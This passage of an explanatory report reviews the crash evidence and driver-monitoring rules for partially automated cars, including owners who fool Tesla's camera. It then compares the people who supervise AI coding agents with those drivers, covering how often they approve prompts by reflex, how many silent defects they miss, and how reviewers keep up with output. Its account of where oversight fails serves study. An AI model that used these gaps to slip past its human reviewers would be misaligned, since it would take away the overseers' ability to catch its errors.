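Insurance claims include many parking-lot collisions that no Level 2 system would prevent. Cicchino therefore examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, counting only rear-end and lane-departure crashes. She compared crashes on highways with those on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use these systems. If the automation were preventing crashes, the reduction should be concentrated on highways.

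The table gives the crash rate of cars with partial automation divided by the rate of cars with only the relevant crash avoidance feature. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Crashes | Limited-access highways | Limit of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

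Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed about a quarter less on highways than Rogues without it, but the difference was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers are less likely to use the system. Something else about the cars or their buyers probably explains the difference. For example, the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and their advantage in lane departures was greatest in the dark.

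The same data cannot rule out harm, because Cicchino did not know when drivers had the systems on. In the Volvo trials, drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. Suppose the BMW drivers used their system for 20%. If it raised or lowered the crash risk by half while it was on, their overall crash rate would rise or fall by 10%, and either change is well within the BMW confidence interval.

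IIHS president David Harkey calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". General Motors says Super Cruise enhances the driving experience and is not a safety feature, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024).

In March 2026, the NTSB called the safety benefits of Level 2 systems "more questionable" than those of emergency braking, and said any benefit must be weighed against the added distraction. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids lane centering because "I will get distracted."

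Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), researchers at the consulting firm Exponent, are more optimistic. In *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, they point out that every statistically significant result in the crash studies they reviewed favors Level 2, including insurance results for Tesla, BMW and Audi. But these insurance studies compare cars with and without Level 2, so emergency braking may explain some of the difference, as it does for the BMWs. The only Super Cruise study that accounted for whether drivers had the system on included eight relevant crashes.

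### Tesla's own crash rates

Tesla has published crash rates with and without Autopilot since 2018. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports up to March 2021. Teslas with Autopilot on crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas with only active safety features on.

Most of that difference may come from the roads. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of other miles. In SHRP 2, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads as on freeways. If Autopilot made no difference, and the freeway crash rate were 1, the averages would be:

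- with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The mix of roads alone would make the crash rate with Autopilot 37% lower than the rate without it. Dividing the reported ratio (0.57) by the ratio expected from the mix of roads (1.07 / 1.71) leaves the Autopilot rate about 9% lower, close to Goodall's figure of 10%.

This correction depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deploys. Goodall judged severe and police-reportable crashes to be the closest match in SHRP 2. But airbag crashes alone were about as frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) as on other roads (26), and at those rates the mix of roads would explain none of Autopilot's advantage. Those rates are based on only about nine crashes, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

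Comparing Teslas with all cars on the road is harder still. Per 100 million miles, SHRP 2 recorded 27 airbag crashes, 668 severe or police-reportable crashes, and 2,602 crashes of any kind. So a carmaker that counts only airbag crashes will look very safe next to an average based on police reports. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners differ in age from other drivers. Goodall estimated that adjusting for driver age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%.

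Tesla also revised its past figures in January 2023, as Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, describes. For the first quarter of 2021, the figures changed as follows:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Without Autopilot, active safety features on | 48.8 | Not reported separately |
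| Without Autopilot, active safety features off | 102.2 | Not reported separately |
| Without Autopilot, all driving | Not reported | 101.6 |

In Tesla's data, the crash rate with Autopilot was 51% lower than in ordinary driving before the revision and 79% lower after it. The new rate for ordinary driving combines the old rates with safety features on and off. It is almost the same as the old rate with them off, although emergency braking switches on every time the car starts. In eight of 11 quarters, the combined rate was higher than both rates it replaced, which is impossible for an average unless the underlying data also changed. Tesla had removed some duplicate and invalid records, but Goodall could not fully explain the results. Lennox and colleagues used rates published after the revision, so the same problem affects their favorable result for Autopilot.

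In 2017, NHTSA reported that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla introduced automated steering. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* reanalyzed the data, obtained through a lawsuit, and found that problems with the mileage records undermined this conclusion.

### What were the drivers doing?

Investigators can often establish that a driver failed to respond, but not always why. In May 2016, a 2015 Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla driver. Automotive Fleet reports that his hands were off the wheel and that NHTSA thought he had probably been distracted for at least 7 seconds. The truck driver told a reporter that a film was playing in the Tesla.

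The 7 seconds match NHTSA's estimate of how long the truck should have been visible, which Electrek also reports. It therefore seems that the distraction was inferred from the driver's failure to react. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since some of the Volvo drivers on the test track hit an obstacle they were looking at.

The evidence of a secondary task is stronger for the March 2018 crash in Mountain View, where the driver of a 2017 Model X had been playing a phone game. Homendy also lists a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, where a 2014 Model S hit a fire truck, and a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, where a 2018 Model 3 hit a truck in much the same way as in Williston. She says overreliance on automation contributed to all four crashes, but drivers can rely too much on automation without doing a secondary task. In the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024,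 one driver was looking at the central screen and the other was probably using a phone.

NHTSA (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, drivers could have seen the scene an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 cases with detailed data, the cars had detected hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine of the 11 drivers received no attention reminder until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine received none during their final period of Autopilot use.

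NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of these crashes, 13 of them fatal, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In 109 cases, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible.

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
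| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings had not kept them attentive.

These figures are good evidence that poor supervision contributes to crashes, but they are not enough to tell whether Autopilot raises the crash rate. Drivers who braked in time usually avoided a crash, so most of them are missing from the data. Other crashes involved problems besides distraction. A loss of traction preceded 145 of them, and in another 111 the driver appeared to have switched off the automated steering by accident.

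### Why the crash record is thin

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, but carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. By December 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, and Ford had submitted 35. These counts are weak evidence of which brand is safer, because Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum.

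Even Tesla misses some crashes, because a car may have no cellular signal or may lose its antenna in the impact. Its cars also mostly transmit data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. Carmakers do not have to report how many miles people drive with the automation on, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from the reports.

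US rules also do not require a car to record whether its automation was on. A 2024 amendment lengthened the required crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add automation status. Investigators needed Ford's help to determine that the two Mach-Es were in BlueCruise mode. Since July 2022, the European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in practice includes Level 2 systems.

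Police reports miss most phone use before crashes. In a study described in IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), researchers matched nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes in four states with data from safe-driving apps. Drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police noted phone use in less than 1% of crashes.

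The gap is larger for handling a phone, the most worrying kind of use. In the two-vehicle crashes, the apps recorded 590 cases of tapping, swiping or other handling, while police recorded 17. The overall figures include screens unlocked for navigation, which drivers may not have been looking at. But people who sign up for a safe-driving app may be more careful than average, so phone use among all drivers could be higher.

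The researchers could not determine whether phone use caused any of these crashes, and the published results do not separate cars with automation on from those with it off. Ordinary police reports are a poor basis for that comparison because they miss most phone use and usually do not show whether the car was steering itself.

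## What do regulators and safety raters require?

Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. The United States has no federal standard for how well a car must monitor its driver, even if the car steers itself. American regulators can act against a system they consider defective, and safety raters on both continents reward better monitoring, but neither sets a minimum for all cars.

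| Source of the requirement | Which cars | What it demands | Since | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | New models, then all new cars | Track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction | 2024, then July 2026 | Yes |
| UN Regulation 171 | Cars with Level 2 systems, in countries that apply it | Check that the driver is engaged, and warn if not | 2024 | Yes |
| US federal law | None | No performance standard for driver monitoring | – | – |
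| Euro NCAP | Cars it rates | Eye tracking, for a top rating | 2023 | No |
| IIHS safeguard ratings | Level 2 systems it tests | Monitoring, reminders and limits on misuse | March 2024 | No |

The EU rule applies whether or not the automation is on, as the NTSB points out, so it also covers manual driving, where the evidence that distraction causes crashes is strongest. The rule is compatible with an American proposal to stop requiring steering wheels in driverless cars, because those cars have no driver to monitor, although *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) presents the two policies as opposites.

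China's industry ministry also proposed a mandatory safety standard in 2025 that would require Level 2 systems to monitor drivers' hands and eyes. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) has been available in China on a limited basis since earlier in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December*.

### Why the United States has no standard

In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a driver-monitoring standard with SAE International and then require new Level 2 cars to meet it. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write a standard alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November.

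A standard would affect a large share of new cars. Among 2023 models from nine carmakers that account for 80% of the American passenger fleet, 54% had lane centering. That count excluded Tesla.

After the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB made broader recommendations. It can't order anyone to follow them. The letters that the NTSB (2026) sent on April 14 ask for different things from each recipient:

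- NHTSA should require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2. The monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts early enough to keep glances short.
- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle.
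- Ford should make the same improvements to its monitoring, require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is, and limit speeding.

The request about speeding concerns a Ford function that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Drivers can use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In the Philadelphia work zone, the function at its loosest setting would have held the Mach-E to 65 mph instead of 72. With 160 meters of visibility, that would have given the driver only about half a second more to react.

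The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, or by mid-July. NHTSA does not appear to have answered publicly. The NTSB also noted that a recent federal standard for emergency braking covers the conditions of both crashes, which involved a stopped vehicle, highway speed and darkness. But NHTSA has moved to give carmakers more time to comply, according to its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

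### How IIHS tests safeguards

IIHS began rating the safeguards in Level 2 systems in March 2024. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems. Only Teammate, in the Lexus LS, earned an "acceptable" rating. Super Cruise in the GMC Sierra and ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link in the Nissan Ariya were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor".

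| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera, a hidden face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or busy | None |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 seconds | Teammate, Super Cruise, both Ford systems |
| Emergency procedure | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help, and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | Super Cruise |
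| Safety features | Work only with the seat belt fastened and with emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | Teammate, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

IIHS also wants drivers to start or confirm every lane change and to be able to steer within the lane without switching off lane centering. Super Cruise failed both tests, which helps explain why it was rated only marginal despite its results in the table.

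Under IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), engineers try to fool the driver monitoring by covering the camera with foil, draping cheesecloth over the driver's face, and strapping a five-pound weight to the steering wheel. The driver also holds a foam block the size of a phone. The engineers run nearly every test three times.

These tests leave out some common conditions. They take place in daylight, and the driver is not allowed to wear sunglasses during eye-tracking tests. The reminder test measures the response to one long lapse, not to repeated short glances like those before the San Antonio crash.

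### Do ratings change what carmakers build?

Fortune (2024) reports that carmakers follow IIHS ratings closely and often change their cars to meet them. After the safeguard ratings came out, Mercedes-Benz said it took the findings very seriously, but objected that the ratings assess protection against misuse, not how well the systems drive. CleanTechnica's *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla* (2024) also reports that Genesis was weeks away from launching its first model with a camera that monitors the driver during assisted driving. Genesis must therefore have decided on the camera before the results appeared.

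The safeguard rating has less influence than it could because it is separate from IIHS's best-known award. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* lists crash tests, headlights and crash prevention among the 2026 criteria, but not the safeguards. The redesigned 2026 Tesla Model Y won the top award. IIHS had expected carmakers to improve their safeguards quickly through software updates, but it does not seem to have released a second round of ratings.

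Euro NCAP puts more pressure on carmakers because a car needs eye tracking to earn the five-star overall rating they want to advertise. An American buyer, by contrast, can easily see a Top Safety Pick+ badge and never learn that the safeguard ratings exist.

### Tesla's recall and the move to a camera

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all the vehicles it had on American roads, for a software update meant to make sure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot. In April 2024, after cars with the update had crashed, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. The IIHS ratings cannot show whether it was, because IIHS tested Tesla software that predates the recall.

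Tesla has also changed how it checks attention. Joe Jefferson, who leads two owners' clubs in California, said early versions of FSD (Supervised) required drivers to move the wheel periodically. The car now relies on a cabin camera, TechSpot reports. Drivers no longer have to nudge the wheel, but they can also leave both hands off it for long periods.

Tesla's public statements about what drivers may do are inconsistent. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company has said Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) both require fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. But in December 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on X that drivers could text with the system on, depending on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel remains illegal in California even when software controls the car, so drivers there could still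 get a ticket if Tesla made its driver-monitoring camera more tolerant of phones.

### Drivers asleep at the wheel

On September 10, 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos found by NBC News that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Seventeen of the videos were from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had checked how Tesla's monitoring performs when something blocks the camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat.

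*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) also reports that owners have fooled the camera with doll heads and photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps while the car drives told NBC News, "As it’s gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Someone too tired to drive also supervises the car poorly, so the message may keep people driving when they should stop and rest.

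If the videos are genuine, they prove that some drivers can defeat the monitoring, but not how many do. People post unusual behavior, and some may stage it. NHTSA has better means of finding out, and is already investigating 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations with FSD on, such as running red lights. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the investigation will consider whether drivers had enough warning or time to step in. If they did not, better monitoring alone would not solve the problem.

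### Europe's decision on the same system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171. Its 18-month assessment covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometers of driving in Europe. Dutch owners must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. By September, five other countries had accepted the Dutch approval without doing their own tests. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers can't check how well the driver monitoring performed.

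In April, *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, warned that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval. Most research on hands-free systems comes from highways, where there are no cyclists and few pedestrians.

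Tesla has since made concessions. It now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

EU countries may vote on December 15, 2026, on whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software for the whole bloc, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Finland gave national approval in November, and Italy's endorsement later that month brought the total to 12 of 27 countries, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). Three more countries might not be enough, because a majority requires 15 countries that together represent 65% of the EU's population. Germany's support is therefore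 valuable because of its size, and its transport minister backed fast approval in October, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). The European Commission still wants further safety changes before it grants approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

### Watch the driver, limit the car or blame the driver?

Tesla and California law both leave responsibility with the driver. This approach needs no new technology, lets careful drivers use the system as they like, and gives the police a simple rule to enforce. NBC News found 13 citations issued to drivers in California.

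But people respond to more than the rules in the manual. Tesla has promoted FSD (Supervised) with a video of a 93-year-old owner. Osmonbekov quotes lawyers who argue that people with slow reactions or poor vision are the least able to supervise it. These lawyers handle injury claims, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is sound. Courts don't always hold the driver solely responsible. In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $243 million.

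Limiting the system protects people even when the driver isn't paying attention. A lower maximum speed makes any crash less severe, and requiring emergency braking to be on whenever the car steers itself provides some backup. Restrictions by type of road are harder to judge. Keeping hands-free driving out of cities protects pedestrians, but it leaves the system available on quiet highways, where owners feel most comfortable looking away from the road. Some drivers who lose the function may text while steering by hand, which could be more dangerous than texting with the system on.

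The NTSB, IIHS and the EU all favor some form of stricter monitoring, probably because it targets drivers' behavior directly and keeps the convenience of partial automation. But it only measures where drivers look, and in the Volvo track experiments some drivers who were looking at the obstacle still crashed. Monitoring therefore works best together with limits on speed and misuse, as the NTSB recommends.

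Nobody has yet established how much any of these rules reduces crashes. In Europe between 2024 and July 2026, new models needed distraction warnings, but carmakers could still sell older models without them. Researchers could compare crash rates in the two groups, although the newer models will also differ in their brakes, screens and buyers.

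## What can people who supervise AI agents learn from these drivers?

People who supervise AI agents share some habits with drivers of partially automated cars. They approve routine steps almost automatically and often miss errors that come without a warning. But they usually have more time than a driver and can undo many mistakes, so they don't need to watch as continuously, though they do need to choose more carefully what to check.

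An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by editing files or running commands. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, the first people to use agents on a large scale.

### How people supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits for the agent, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it run. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

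Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. By January 2026, one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 12 daily users of AI agents what they do while the agent works. Ten often watched the agent, eleven switched to other work, and seven used their phones or social media. In a later experiment, 16 people made videos or web tools with an agent. Their median wait was 76 seconds, and they spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs. The 35% doesn't include phone use, and one participant used a phone so that the agent could stay visible on the screen.

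Companies also have to review what agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output of pull requests, or proposed code changes. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
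|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. If these figures have the same baseline as the growth in volume, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. Reviewers left written comments on about two thirds more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster.

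Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found a similar gap in a small sample of 230 agent-written changes that developers merged in May and June 2026. Of these, 44% had no human reviewer on record, although someone may have read the code without leaving a review.

### Who compares agents with cars?

Several papers have adapted the driving levels to AI agents, including *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, as the driving levels do.

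The levels on these scales do not always match the levels for cars. A Level 3 car does not need supervision until it signals the driver to take over. But *Data Agents* (2026) keeps human supervision at Level 3 and drops it at Level 4. On Dan Shapiro's scale, described by Willison (2026), a Level 3 developer reviews code full-time. *Vibe Coding and Autonomous Driving* (2025) places GitHub Copilot's agent at Level 3 and then compares it with Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The software company Tessl puts today's coding agents at Level 2 and calls the constant supervision exhausting. Level 2 is the better match for an agent whose user has to catch its mistakes.

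Seampoint's *A Tale of Three AI Cars* argues that the human brain cannot do the job of a supervisor who is fully responsible but not engaged. The job is hard to do reliably, but it is not impossible, since 72% of the drivers in the Volvo experiments without a warning avoided the obstacle.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. Their evidence of lost skills comes largely from other kinds of automation and from users' self-reports, so the long-term effect of coding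 agents is still uncertain.

### Does reliability draw attention away?

People who have used Claude Code more are less likely to approve its work step by step. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This resembles the drivers who did more high-risk tasks as they spent more hours using Level 2. The figures also have a similar weakness, because people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

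Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but users who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, because they can redirect the agent at the next prompt. Some interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, while in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.

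*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect, in the other two.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to make them relax. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

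None of these studies varied how often an agent fails over weeks of use. The idea that the same person would check a more reliable agent less therefore still rests mostly on an analogy with driving, though some users describe doing this. Checking less can also be sensible. If an agent makes half as many errors, people find half as many per check, and their time may be better spent elsewhere unless the remaining errors are more serious.

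### Do easy approvals train people to click?

New Tesla users learned to answer Autopilot's reminders by nudging the wheel. An AI agent's approval prompt ought to work better, because it shows the command the user is about to allow.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

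Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment that replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the idea that clicking becomes a habit, but most testers missed the command even early in the session, when they had had little time to form one. They may have brought the habit with them, or taken less care because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Willison (2026), a software developer, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

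Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may get more thought because it comes at a natural pause and covers a whole piece of work. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates do not measure attention in the same way.

People started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off, in data from before the automated check became the default. Feng and colleagues, whom Ou quotes, argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval carries similar risks to a fully autonomous one.

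Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions into one review, scheduling breaks, and rotating people between tasks. They also suggest planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This is much easier with agents than with cars, because researchers could surprise each Volvo driver only once, but a company can plant a harmless mistake every week and remove it before anyone uses the code. All these remedies still need testing with agents, and employers could misuse the results from planted errors to monitor their staff.

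### Can people be busy checking and still miss the error?

The best evidence on agents concerns the difference between checking and understanding. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and in most cases they did more than rely on those checks. The table shows what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks that had a usable result.

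| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

The last figure includes two errors that participants fixed without following all the earlier steps. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the balance was not zero.

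Participants were also poor judges of their own success. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured attention by keystrokes would have counted that time as inattention, and a steering-wheel sensor likewise misjudges attention when a driver reads a message with their hands on the wheel.

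In the second round, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they recognized errors more often. They had seen their first-round results before the second round began. Such feedback may help, but practice and a suspicion that the tasks contained traps could also explain the improvement.

Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. He and colleagues found that the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. But a reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though there may be errors that nobody has noticed yet.

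### How much notice and context do supervisors need?

Drivers can grasp the wheel long before they understand the traffic, and developers face a similar problem with code they did not write. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed one developer who spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Others found that correcting an agent partway through a task often failed, so they stopped it and started again with a new prompt.

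Switching between an agent and a side task is also disruptive. Six of the 16 people in the experiment by Pu and colleagues described having to break off a side task to check whether the agent had stalled or needed them. Some also had other agents running in other tabs, a problem drivers do not have.

Pu and colleagues tested a side panel that listed decisions the agent made and let users discuss them while it worked. Time on other tabs fell from 35% to 13% of the wait, and six people discovered unwanted decisions before the agent finished. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. They did not test whether people with the panel caught more errors in total.

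An agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are like a car's takeover requests, except that the agent can wait for an answer. They do not help when the agent makes a mistake without showing uncertainty, just as a driver gets no takeover request when the car's automation fails silently.

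These studies support the view that supervisors need context, but they do not measure how long a supervisor needs to regain it. Takeover times from driving research do not provide a useful estimate, because understanding a program can take minutes or hours.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The San Antonio driver had about 12 seconds to see the stopped Honda. Someone reviewing an agent's finished work can usually take as long as necessary, but deadlines and the volume of work still create pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the amount of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The review figures from He and colleagues are consistent with this concern.

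Most agent actions can also be reversed. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people had to approve only those, they would see about one prompt for every 125 actions. The estimate comes from Claude's own classification, and this approach would work only if a system could reliably identify irreversible actions. Even then, people can reverse a mistake only if they notice it. A company can correct faulty billing code in minutes, but it may already have charged thousands of customers the wrong amount.

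*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) likewise argues for requiring human approval only where a person can judge competently, because adding approvals everywhere would make people more complacent. Drivers can't limit their supervision to chosen points, because a hazard could appear at any moment.

Secondary tasks therefore matter less while an agent is working than while a car is moving. Answering email while an agent drafts code is reasonable if someone reviews the code properly before it is used. Answering email during that review, or while approving an irreversible action, is closer to texting while driving.

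A driver who looks ahead can normally see a stopped car and knows that it is dangerous, but a person can look straight at an agent's code and see nothing wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, eye movements did not reliably predict who would find the error, and programming skill was a better guide. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a company that picks reviewers by how much they use agents may be picking the wrong people.
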